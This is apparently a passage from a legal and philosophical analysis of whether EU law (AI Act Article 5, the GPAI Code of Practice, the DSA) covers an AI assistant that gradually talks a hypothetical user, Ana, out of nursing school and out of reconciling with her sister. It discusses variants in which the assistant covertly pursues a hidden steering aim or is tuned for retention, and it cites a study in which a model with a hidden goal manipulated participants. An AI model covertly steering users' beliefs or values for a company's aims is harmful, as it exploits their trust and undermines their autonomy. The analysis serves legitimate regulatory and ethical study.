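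The hidden-aim variant meets the condition most easily on this reading. Ana did not know about the instruction to steer her, so she lacked information that was plainly relevant to her decision. In the drift variant, a regulator would have to show that the slant in the assistant's answers could have made a difference, which would be hard to do from one user's conversations. For the minor variant, and perhaps the vulnerable-user variant, the separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) requires distorted behaviour but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so a regulator could avoid most of the argument about what "informed" means.

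A court that followed the guidelines would probably choose this reading over the stricter one. It would then have to decide whether the life decision caused significant harm.

### If the small decisions to keep talking count

Ana also made about 240 smaller decisions, one each night, to open the app and talk. The company's logs record these decisions, unlike a gradual change in belief. The company can also test what affects them by comparing users who receive a particular kind of message with users who do not. Nobody can run the same comparison on Ana's one decision about nursing school.

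*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* gives some support for treating such decisions as distorted. It concludes that manipulative goodbye messages keep users talking through psychological pressure rather than enjoyment. A person who stays under that pressure is arguably taking a decision they would not otherwise have taken. But Ana's assistant sends no such messages in the basic case. She seems to come back because she likes talking to it, and people are free to spend their evenings on things they like.

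Each decision is also very small, but material distortion requires a substantial impact. A lawyer could argue that 240 small distortions add up to a large one. The guidelines mention cumulative effects when they discuss the severity of harm, but not when they explain distortion, so it is unclear whether this argument would work.

The distorted behaviour must also cause the harm. If that behaviour is talking too much, a regulator would have to show that the additional conversations harmed Ana. This is most plausible in the retention variant, where the company tuned the assistant to keep her talking, so she heard more of its one-sided answers, and her aims faded. In the drift variant, there may be no sign that she talked more than she otherwise would have. Ana's own complaint would probably be about nursing school, and she might not regard the evenings she spent talking to the assistant as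 a loss.

### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

Another part of the AI Act deals with risks from general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that chatbots run on. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which come with very capable models and can spread widely. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which is voluntary, describes how developers can do this. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to a small number of providers. If Ana's assistant runs on another company's model, these duties would fall on that company.

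The code specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", targeting either large numbers of people or those who take high-stakes decisions. Because the definition says "behaviour or beliefs", a change in beliefs is enough. The code emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people do not notice or cannot reasonably detect. The distortion can work through deception, personalised targeting or persuasion, although the ban in Article 5 exempts lawful persuasion.

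This is closer to value-shifting conversation than anything in Article 5, but "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that someone, or perhaps the model, is pursuing an aim, so the drift variant is hard to fit in. Ana is also only one person, though a model that discouraged millions of users in the same way could affect a large population, and the code lists a model's number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk.

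A duty to assess and reduce a risk is different from a ban. A developer that has signed the code identifies and analyses the risk, then decides whether it is acceptable using criteria from its own safety framework. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer may release the model even though it will probably change some people's beliefs. But a system that meets all the conditions of Article 5 may not go on the market.

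But the duty applies earlier and does not depend on proving what happened to any one user. A developer that never examined the risk of manipulation would fail to follow the code even if no user had changed their mind, while one that examined it carefully could comply in full even if Ana lost both of her aims. The code also requires signatories to report serious incidents. If someone's mental health is seriously harmed, they have up to 15 days to report it after learning that their model was involved. A user who says she is happier is unlikely to appear in such a report.

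### The argument from freedom of thought

Article 10 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change one's belief. The Convention allows states to limit how people manifest their beliefs in some circumstances, but not what they think. Some lawyers and human-rights bodies argue that this freedom should also protect people from technology that interferes with how they form their beliefs.

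*Freedom of thought*, a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, gives the most direct support for this view. Ahmed Shaheed, who wrote it, was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert whose reports do not bind states. He describes freedom of thought as part of the *forum internum*, a person's inner mental space, and examines four proposed parts of the right: not having to reveal one's thoughts, not being punished for them, not having them impermissibly altered, and living in an environment that makes free thought possible. He looks for possible violations in seven areas, including existing and emerging technologies. On this account, an impermissible change to someone's thoughts would be a wrong in itself, whether or not a decision followed. Much would depend on which changes are impermissible, since teachers and friends change people's thoughts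 all the time.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and whose members are parties to the Convention, had raised a similar concern two years earlier. Its *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) warns that people may become unable to form opinions and take decisions independently of automated systems. It also notes that machine-learning tools can increasingly influence emotions and thoughts, sometimes subliminally. The declaration is not binding and is mainly about targeted messages and political or social behaviour, but it treats forming an opinion and taking a decision as two things worth protecting.

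These sources could affect how a court interprets Article 5. EU courts interpret legislation in line with the Charter as far as the legislation's wording allows, and the Commission lists freedom of thought among the rights that the prohibitions aim to uphold. A court could therefore hold that a life decision is distorted when an assistant has manipulated the values behind it, but it could not easily drop the requirement that behaviour be distorted. The Charter also mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so Ana would normally need a law such as the AI Act to bring a case against a company.

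Opponents reply that a state that polices influence on opinions threatens the same freedom. To find that an assistant distorted Ana's values, an authority would need some idea of what they would otherwise have been, and might have to read months of her private conversations. A government could use the same power against religious or political ideas it disliked. The freedom to change one's beliefs includes changing them because someone was persuasive. Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to receive ideas, and the Commission also lists it among the rights behind the bans. In the United States, the First Amendment makes this objection stronger.

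The European Court of Human Rights has considered this problem in cases about human persuaders. In *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993), Greece had convicted a Jehovah's Witness of proselytism after he discussed religion with a woman at her home. The Court found that the conviction violated his freedom of religion, because the Greek courts had not shown that he used improper means. It accepted that states may act against improper proselytism, which can include putting pressure on people in distress or need. In *Larissis v Greece* (1998), it allowed Greece to punish air force officers for trying to convert airmen under their command, but not for trying to convert civilians.

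These judgments suggest that a state can restrict some ways of changing people's beliefs without deciding which beliefs are better. In Ana's case, an authority could examine whether the assistant hid the direction of its influence or exploited what it knew about her, without judging whether an easy life is a good one. The comparison with the airmen is limited because Ana can close the app and the assistant has no authority over her. The variant in which Ana is vulnerable is closer to the Court's concern about people in distress, especially if she talks to almost no one but the assistant.

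## Significant harm when the user ends up satisfied

Even if a court accepts that the assistant distorted Ana's decision to let the nursing school's deadline pass, the provider has broken Article 5(1)(a) only if that decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to cause it. Ana's testimony about harm would help the provider, since her rating of her life rose from 6 to 8.

### Kinds of harm and the threshold

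The AI Act does not define significant harm. *Recital 29*, which covers manipulation, refers "in particular" to important adverse impacts on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. The European Commission's guidelines describe the main kinds of harm. Physical harm covers injury, illness and damage to property. Financial and economic harm includes losing money, financial exclusion and economic instability. Psychological harm means adverse effects on someone's mental health and "psychological and emotional well-being". Several kinds can occur together, as when addictive design causes anxiety that stops someone sleeping.

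The harm can also fall on someone other than the user. Ana's sister may still want to make peace, so Ana's contentment doesn't rule out harm to her sister. But it is hard to argue that a quarrel that merely continues does the sister significant harm.

The Commission judges whether harm is significant by its severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold. Brief and reversible effects may not, unless they happen often.

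Ana's losses are hard to assess by these criteria. Giving up a career can last a lifetime, but nursing schools take applications every year and she could call her sister tomorrow, so she could reverse both losses if she still wanted to. Scale would matter if the assistant had a million users like her, but the Commission also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant, so many trivial harms are not enough. It looks for "objective and observable effects" when assessing severity, and Ana's life looks much the same from the outside as it did eight months ago.

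The Commission derived these factors by analogy from other EU law, and it cites two judgments on nature conservation. In one, *Waddenvereniging* (2004), about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the Court of Justice held that a project likely to undermine a protected site's conservation objectives is likely to have a significant effect on the site. A bold lawyer could argue that a person's own objectives should matter in the same way, which would make Ana's loss of two long-held aims significant. But the analogy fails because the nightly conversations changed Ana's objectives themselves, whereas a fishing project does not change the conservation objectives used to assess it.

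A change can also be important without being harmful. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the Act's test of significant harm narrower than the GDPR's test for automated decisions, which is whether they significantly affect a person. Political targeting, for example, could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm. Dropping a planned career significantly affects Ana's life, but it did not necessarily harm her.

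Harm that has not happened yet can still be "reasonably likely". An authority would ask whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen it and whether they took suitable measures to prevent it. The Commission wants an objective judgment based on accepted technical and scientific criteria, and harm can count even if it may take a long time to appear. Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that may only emerge over time. Even an eight-month trial of Ana's assistant might not reveal the harm, because the company would see satisfaction scores going up.

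### The Commission's chatbot examples

The guidelines' main example of psychological harm is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to influence users' "feelings, dispositions, and opinions". Users become emotionally dependent on it and behave as if addicted, which can lead to suicidal behaviour or a risk to other people. The app changes people's opinions, as Ana's assistant does, but the harm the Commission identifies is the dependence and the danger that follows. The harms in its other chatbot examples are similarly serious. One chatbot encourages self-harm, and the well-being chatbot gives exercise advice that could lead to a heart attack.

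The Commission's examples of systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm are more revealing. In one, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The users suffer stress and discomfort, but the Commission considers this temporary and outweighed by the long-term benefits to their health. In another, a music platform detects users' moods and picks songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission sees no significant harm because users are just listening to music and do not become anxious or depressed.

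The European Commission returned to the subject in its review of the prohibitions, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It concluded that the most harmful self-help chatbots could fall under the existing bans, and it plans to monitor companions and mental-support chatbots closely. Part of its evidence was 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, which collects them mostly from news coverage. That method would probably miss Ana, because news outlets are unlikely to report on a woman who enjoys talking to her assistant and has not applied to nursing school.

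### Three theories of well-being

To harm someone is normally to make their life go worse than it otherwise would have. Judging whether that has happened requires a view of what makes a life go well. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorts the main views into three groups, based on whether they hold that a life goes well through pleasure or felt satisfaction, through the fulfilment of desires, or through a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. The table applies these views to the basic Ana case.

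| Theory | What the rise from 6 to 8 means | Did the assistant harm Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| Felt satisfaction | Her life feels better | Probably not |
| Fulfilment of her old desires | Very little, since she has achieved neither aim | Yes |
| Fulfilment of her new desires | She has most of what she now wants | No |
| Objective goods | She has more of one good, enjoyment | Yes, if work and family ties outweigh the extra calm |

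**Felt satisfaction** gives the company its best defence, but even here the figures don't establish whether Ana was harmed. They compare her before and after, whereas harm depends on how she would have fared otherwise. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) defines harm as being worse off overall than with no companion, or than with a more responsibly designed one. An equally friendly assistant without the slant might also have raised Ana's satisfaction to 8, and she might still be applying to nursing school.

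Whether Ana is better off also depends on the period measured. Suppose that three years of training would have lowered her rating to 5, and that working as a nurse would then have raised it to 9. By giving up, she gains 3 points a year for three years and then loses 1 point a year. In total, she is ahead for twelve years and behind from the thirteenth. All of these numbers are guesses, as a company would point out. Ana may also feel no better than before and have lowered her standards, so that she now gives an 8 to the same evenings she used to give a 6.

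Under **desire theories**, whether Ana was harmed depends on which of her desires count. The eight months were a failure by the desires she had at the start, but she is doing well by the ones she has now. Her original desires are a doubtful standard because people often outgrow desires without being harmed, as when a boy who wanted to drive trains becomes a contented accountant. Counting only her present desires is also a problem, because a company could then benefit people by making them want less.

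In a similar example from Parfit, someone gets you addicted to a drug and gives you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you wake up with a very strong desire for it, which you satisfy at once. If a good life is one with many satisfied desires, the addiction has improved yours. Parfit's solution is to count only desires about one's life as a whole, and hardly anyone wants to live as an addict. This helps less with Ana, because the assistant changed her desires about her life as a whole.

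**Objective-list theories** usually count close relationships, achievement, knowledge and health as goods. Ana has lost a chance at two of these and gained some peace of mind. The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose the goods and decide how much each one matters. A quiet life with undemanding work can contain plenty of friendship and knowledge, and ranking it below a nurse's life would need a good argument.

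### Adaptive preferences

The philosophical work on adaptive preferences is largely about people in Ana's position, who are satisfied because they want less. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. For Elster, an adaptive preference forms without the person noticing, to relieve the frustration of wanting something out of reach. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and with learning from experience. If the grapes came within reach, the fox would probably want them again, but a person who had learned that they dislike grapes would not.

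Ana fits this account only in part. The assistant made nursing school seem like too much work when it was still open to her, rather than helping her accept a real limit. But Elster's contrast suggests a useful test, which is offering Ana a place with a grant and daytime shifts and seeing whether she wants to go again. If she does, she had adapted to the difficulties. If she doesn't, she may have learned something about herself, or the assistant may have changed her more thoroughly than the fox changed himself.

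Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against measuring welfare by how people feel. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as bad or indifferent, although there was little reason to think the widows were healthier. Sen argues that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to expect little and stop complaining. He proposes measuring welfare instead by what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities.

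Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) turns this into a list of ten central capabilities. She describes women in India who accepted lower pay than men, or violence from their husbands, as part of being a woman. Nussbaum wants governments to secure the capabilities and leave people free not to use them, so she would not object to Ana staying out of nursing. But her list includes practical reason, the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and think critically about it. She could object if the assistant had weakened that ability. Under the AI Act, however, weakened judgment falls under the condition on distorted behaviour, and an authority would still have to find a separate harm.

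Critics reply that the label lets outsiders dismiss what people say about their own lives. Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who veil. They can list the drawbacks and advantages of veiling, and they are knowingly making the best of limited options. Elizabeth Barnes's *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) similarly argues that other people too readily explain away disabled people's contentment. Many people in their thirties drop an ambition and are glad they did, and Ana could fairly resent a regulator who treated her relief as a sign of harm.

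One defender of the concept, Serene Khader, reserves the label in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) for preferences incompatible with a person's basic flourishing, and treats such preferences as a reason to talk to people rather than overrule them. This answers much of the objection, but it probably also excludes Ana, who can flourish without being a nurse. Another reply is that a preference is suspect because of how it arose, not what it is for, since nobody would question Ana's conclusion if she had reached it after a week of work experience on a hospital ward.

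The ban is less paternalistic than a rule about how people should live, because a finding against the company would not oblige Ana to apply to nursing school or call her sister. But she might lose an assistant she likes, and an authority would have publicly declared that her contentment is the result of harm.

### Which theory the law assumes

The AI Act does not specify a theory of well-being, and the European Commission's guidelines contain traces of more than one. The phrase "emotional well-being" and the music platform example both suggest that feelings matter. The smoking example points towards an objective-list theory, in which some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The Commission treats the benefit to the smokers' health as outweighing the stress, without asking whether they enjoy giving up or saying that they had wanted to.

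Ana's lawyer could use this example to argue that if temporary discomfort is not significant harm when it leads to a lasting good, temporary comfort should not rule out significant harm when it leads to a lasting loss. The argument is sound but limited, because the recital mentions health and money but not the loss of a vocation or a relationship with a sister.

*Reaching the last mile* (2026), which examines patient-support chatbots, suggests that it is more plausible to claim a motivational chatbot's nudges serve the patient's best interest when the chatbot has a clear medical purpose. Ana's assistant has no medical purpose, so its provider would have to explain how an easier life was in her interest, though in practice her own rating might be a sufficient explanation.

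The guidelines come closest to an objective list when they discuss children. The Commission says a service that keeps children dependent may shape "their values, beliefs" and steer their behaviour in harmful ways, and it counts damage to empathy, social skills and normal development as serious. So in the variant where the user is a minor, a 15-year-old's report of being happier would not settle whether there was significant harm. The Commission has written nothing comparable about the values of a healthy adult.

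Manipulation may also be harmful in itself, whatever happens to the person afterwards. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to bypass a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt changes the person's beliefs or behaviour against their own interest. They read Article 5 as concerned mainly with outcomes. That seems right, because the Act requires harm in addition to a manipulative technique, and this requirement would be redundant if every manipulation were harmful enough to meet it.

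Their experiments also show that it is difficult to infer the effect of manipulative tactics from their use. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, people discussed public policy, finance or health with a Google model that had a hidden goal. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of its manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. An authority therefore could not infer from the number of slanted remarks in Ana's chat history that she had come to harm. Because causing serious harm would be unethical, the researchers used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for it. In Ana's case, everybody already accepts that those changes occurred.

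### Looking for outward signs

An authority could try to avoid deciding what a good life is by looking for effects that count as bad on almost any theory, such as isolation, lost income or worse health. This fits the Commission's emphasis on observable effects and is probably the sensible approach for most chatbot cases.

It would cover some versions of Ana's case. In the vulnerable-user variant, she might see even fewer people or stop treatment for her depression, and a doctor could document both. In the retention variant, longer conversations might keep her from sleeping enough. In the minor variant, her marks might fall and she might lose friends.

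Lost income is less certain to count as significant harm. If nurses earn €500 a month more than Ana does now, her decision costs her €6,000 a year in later earnings, before subtracting the cost of training. That is far more than the €160 she paid for the assistant. But the guidelines' examples of financial harm involve losses from sources such as fraudulent products, and an authority might hesitate to treat a salary she never had as a loss.

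The basic case, the drift variant and the hidden-aim variant may show no outward signs of harm. Ana had already fallen out with her sister when she began using the assistant, so she is no more isolated than before. She has the same job and sleeps well. The hidden-aim variant is the most troubling because it involves a lie and a plan to change her aims, yet it may not meet the harm condition. If one of her aims had been to write a novel, the argument about lost income would not apply either.

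Outward signs can also mislead. If an assistant had encouraged Ana to go back to nursing school, she would have had less money, sleep and time with friends for three years. An authority that looked only at these signs would find more evidence of harm by that assistant than by the one that talked her out of going. It could correct this by considering her career over the long term, but then it would be judging which life is better for her.

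### Krook's doubts and recital 29

Krook doubts that the Act can prevent harm from a feedback loop in which a chatbot reinforces a person's bad emotional state over weeks, months or years of conversation. His main example is a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. On one reading, the manipulation ban covers this case, but Krook thinks it would be very hard to show that the chatbot manipulated the man "purposefully". He also thinks it would be difficult to attribute the death to the chatbot alone, because the man was already in despair.

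Recital 29 partly addresses this problem, because it includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". Krook agrees, citing an earlier draft of the recital. The European Commission cites the recital for cumulative effects under both the manipulation ban and the separate ban on exploiting vulnerable groups, and notes that psychological harm may build up without being immediately apparent. A company could object that the words about accumulation apply only to the exploitation ban, because they come straight after a sentence on vulnerable groups.

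Krook also discusses the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old to whom Instagram and Pinterest had recommended thousands of images and videos about depression and self-harm. The coroner found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. Krook treats this as a precedent for harm that accumulates, where no single image would have been enough to cause it. A British coroner's conclusion does not bind EU courts, but it shows that an official inquiry can attribute harm to a long series of small influences.

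Krook's doubts about proof are therefore a bigger obstacle under Article 5 than the length of the process, and they apply to users who were visibly distressed and whose deaths were clearly significant harm. Elsewhere he mentions the years that people can lose to mindless scrolling, which is closer to what happened to Ana. Recital 29 allows an authority to add up her 240 evenings, but each evening must contribute something that counts as harm, and Ana enjoyed nearly all of them.

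## Who counts as vulnerable

A regulator who cannot prove that Ana's assistant used a manipulative technique may still be able to rely on Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act. This ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". As under Article 5(1)(a), the exploitation must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely.

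Article 5(1)(b) does not mention techniques, so an open and truthful assistant can still breach it by taking advantage of one of the listed vulnerabilities. A regulator also does not have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people in these groups already have less capacity to make such decisions and cannot protect themselves as other adults might. The text refers only to behaviour and never to a decision, which could help in Ana's case, since she never decided to give up on her sister. But the Commission wants terms the two bans share to have the same meaning, so a court might look for a decision anyway.

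Although these conditions are easier to meet, the list of grounds is closed. The vulnerability can be of any kind, including cognitive, emotional or physical, but it must result from the person belonging to one of the listed groups. Article 5(1)(b) does not cover exploiting anyone else's weaknesses, although Article 5(1)(a) may.

### The three grounds

The age ground covers everyone under 18, as well as older people, whether or not they have dementia. The Commission's examples include an AI toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that targets older people with scams. The age ground does not cover Ana, who is 34, but it plainly applies in the variant where the user is a minor.

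Recital 29 takes its definition of disability from an EU directive on accessible products and services. The definition covers people with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with various barriers, may hinder their full participation in society. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. An app does not exploit disabled people merely because they find it hard to use.

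The European Parliament added "a specific social or economic situation" as a ground during the negotiations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2024) describes this ground as vaguer than the other two. Recital 29 mentions people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, but only as examples. The Commission says temporary circumstances may also count, including unemployment, heavy debt and migration status. One of its examples is a system that advertises predatory loans to people in poor postcodes.

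Another example is closer to value-shifting conversation because the chatbot influences what people believe. A chatbot that talks to the general public detects discontent among some migrants and pushes them towards extremist views, including support for violence. Its developer need not have built it for migrants. However, the danger is much easier to see than in Ana's case.

### What it means to exploit a vulnerability

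The Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability in a way that harms the person or someone else. The word "objectively" suggests that exploitation need not be intentional. But a worse effect on vulnerable people does not seem to be enough. In the Commission's view, a system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. It does if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, and does not correct it.

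Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, ask whether the ban applies only if the system has information about the person's weakness and acts on it. They think the Act leaves this open. An advertising platform that detects a user's money problems and bombards them with payday loans acts on such information. A health service that recommends expensive treatments without considering the user's budget may also drive them into debt, but it does not use any information about their finances. The Commission's example of biased training data suggests that the health service would usually escape the ban.

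This is a problem for the vulnerable-user variant, in which the assistant behaves as it does in the basic case. Depression can make effort seem pointless, so a remark about night shifts may affect Ana more than it would someone else. If the assistant makes the same remarks to everybody, her depression makes her easier to harm, but it is doubtful that the assistant is using it. The case is stronger if the assistant remembered her low moods and learned that on bad evenings she liked being told the application could wait. It is stronger still if the company's data showed that depressed users were dropping their plans and the company changed nothing.

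When both bans seem to apply, the Commission advises authorities to apply Article 5(1)(a) if the exploitation works regardless of a person's specific vulnerabilities, and to consider the effect on vulnerable users under that ban. Article 5(1)(b) applies if the system targets a listed group or aims to exploit its vulnerabilities. A regulator dealing with an assistant that discourages everyone might therefore have to prove that it uses a manipulative technique.

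### Depression

Whether Ana's depression is a disability depends mainly on how long it lasts, and the AI Act does not specify a number of months. The Court of Justice has interpreted a very similar definition in employment law. In *HK Danmark* (2013), it held that an illness, curable or not, can be a disability if it causes a long-term limitation. In *Daouidi* (2016), it added that a limitation may be long-term if there is no clear prospect of short-term recovery. Neither case was about depression, and a court might not apply them directly to the AI Act, but they are probably the best guide.

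On this approach, some people with depression would qualify and many would not. *Duration of major depressive episodes in the general population* (Spijker et al., 2002) followed 250 people in the Netherlands who had recently become depressed. Half recovered within three months, but almost a fifth were still depressed after two years. If Ana was depressed throughout the eight months, with no recovery in sight, and it kept her from working or seeing people, she would have a good argument that she qualifies. Someone whose depression lasted ten weeks probably would not qualify, even if they were just as easy to influence during that time.

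### Loneliness, grief and divorce

The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, so it is not "specific from a socio-economic perspective". In its view, a specific situation means having a certain legal status or belonging to a vulnerable social or economic group. On this reading, Ana's isolation helps her case under Article 5(1)(b) only if it is part of how her depression disables her.

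A lawyer could challenge this exclusion. The Act refers to a social *or* economic situation, and seeing almost nobody for months is a social situation in the ordinary sense of the words. The Commission's reasoning is also inconsistent, because anyone can lose their job too, and it accepts that temporary unemployment may count. The guidelines recognise that many older people are isolated and that a system may exploit this to manipulate them more effectively, so it is odd to treat isolation as irrelevant for younger adults.

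The Commission's position has practical advantages, though. An authority can check whether someone is unemployed or in debt, whereas loneliness is a feeling that comes and goes. A company facing the Act's highest fines should be able to tell in advance whom the ban protects. A court that interprets the prohibitions narrowly would probably follow the Commission here.

The guidelines do not mention grief, but the same reasoning would normally exclude it because anyone can experience it. A widowed person might still qualify, since widowhood is a legal status and can bring a sudden loss of income. Someone with a severe case of prolonged grief disorder, which the World Health Organization recognises as an illness, might qualify as disabled, but doctors can diagnose it only after at least six months. Someone whose closest friend died last month would not qualify on either ground.

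Divorce has a better chance of qualifying because it changes a person's legal status and often leaves them poorer. But the vulnerability must be due to the person's situation, and divorced people as a group are not obviously vulnerable. A court would be more likely to protect someone left in debt or homeless by a divorce than someone who was only heartbroken, even though the heartbroken person may be the one who talks to an assistant every night.

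### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

In consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive normally judges a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer. Suppose an AI assistant asks subscribers who try to cancel whether they are ready to face the evenings alone. If most people ignore the question and cancel, the practice probably does not distort the average consumer's decision, even if many depressed subscribers stay.

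The directive has two exceptions, and in both a court considers the average member of a group. The first applies if a trader directs a practice at a particular group. The second applies if a practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour only of an identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. In the example, the court could then ask how the average subscriber with depression would respond. If those subscribers had told the assistant about their depression, the company would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the effect.

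Even this test relies on an average. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the average consumer's perspective is helpful when an AI system sends highly personalised messages. An assistant that remembers eight months of conversations can respond to Ana's particular worries, which the average person with depression may not share.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would change the wording of the vulnerability test. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 5(3) of the proposal keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any misfortune or other circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The Commission took the last phrase from the current directive's rule on aggressive practices, which already forbids traders from exploiting a misfortune they know about to influence a purchase. The proposal would also make misfortune relevant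 when a court decides whose perspective to use.

The table applies the three tests to an adult user. For the two consumer laws, it shows only whether the user counts as vulnerable. A court would still have to find an effect on the user's economic behaviour.

| User's situation | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Current directive, Article 5(3) | Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
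| Depression lasting years | Probably, as a disability | Very likely, as a mental infirmity | Probably, as a disability |
| Depression lasting ten weeks | Probably not | Probably, as a mental infirmity | Possibly, as a grave circumstance |
| Loneliness | No, in the Commission's view | Not listed | Only if it is severe |
| Recent bereavement | Doubtful | Not listed | Probably |
| Recent divorce | Mainly if it causes hardship | Not listed | Possibly |

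The new wording may change less than it appears to, because the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive already says vulnerability can depend on context, although that guidance is not binding. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see the wording as one of several places where the proposal consolidates existing interpretations. They welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

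Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's public consultation, lists advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" among the practices of concern. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal's article on personalised advertising omits this ban. The article instead covers minors and the use of sensitive personal data.

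### Whether everyone is vulnerable

Many scholars reject the idea that vulnerable people are a separate group. Martha Fineman's *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) argues that vulnerability is part of being human, because anyone can be injured, fall ill or suffer misfortune. Florencia Luna's *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009) describes vulnerability as layers that people can gain or lose as their circumstances change. On Luna's account, Ana might have one layer because of her quarrel with her sister and another because she is tired of her job, and she could lose either within a month.

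Software that adapts to each user strengthens this argument. A traditional advertiser must guess which groups are easy to influence, but an assistant can learn what works on one person by talking to them. Someone with no disability and a good income still has bad days and sensitive subjects, and Ana tells the assistant about hers. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in their policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, attribute the problem to a structural imbalance of power between companies and consumers. They argue that manipulative and addictive designs steer users' "behaviour and goals over time", which is close to what happened to Ana. They want the law to state that exploiting this "digital vulnerability" breaches the professional care that traders owe consumers.

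Galli and Novelli think the AI Act could already accommodate a similar idea. They argue that people are vulnerable in every interaction with an AI system, to a degree that depends on the system's purpose, where people use it, how autonomous it is, how it communicates and what it looks like. Ana talks to her AI adviser at home, at night and in ordinary language, which may encourage trust. Galli and Novelli also draw on sociology, where a social situation is an encounter in which people have roles, goals and expectations. A conversation between an AI adviser and a user who depends on it fits that description, so they propose treating it as a "specific social situation" under Article 5(1)(b). Ana could then count as vulnerable even in the basic case, where she doesn't have depression.

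This proposal does not fit the Act well, though it is attractive. Recital 29 describes situations likely to make people "more vulnerable to exploitation", which implies a comparison with others, and the Commission requires a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. The proposal could also make much of Article 5(1)(a) redundant. If using an assistant were enough to make someone vulnerable, a regulator could nearly always use the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which does not require a manipulative technique.

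Critics also doubt that such a broad concept can guide companies. An essay on the blog Transformative Private Law argues that if everyone is potentially vulnerable, the term becomes too vague to identify who deserves extra protection. It adds that the concept still has some value as a reminder that consumers differ and have interests beyond money. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank, argues that the EU already has a mature framework based on established categories of vulnerability. A provider can design a separate service for children, but not for everyone who might be going through a difficult period.

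Trying to identify vulnerable users would create a privacy problem too. To find out which of its users are depressed, a company would have to analyse their conversations for signs of illness, and the GDPR gives health data special protection. The company could then use the same analysis to exploit those users.

A rule about conduct would avoid part of this difficulty. The law could forbid companies to let their assistants use any user's signs of distress to keep them talking or steer their choices. Providers could test for that before release without diagnosing anyone. The rule would protect Ana if the assistant had learned to discourage her when she was low, but it would not cover an assistant that gave every user the same comfortable advice every night.

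## Dark patterns and online interfaces under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates conduct and protects every user, vulnerable or not. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), providers of online platforms must not "design, organise or operate" their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article does not require significant harm, so the company could not defend itself simply by showing that Ana now rates her life 8 out of 10. According to *Recital 67*, a practice can distort choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a case based on the drift variant would not fail for lack of intent.

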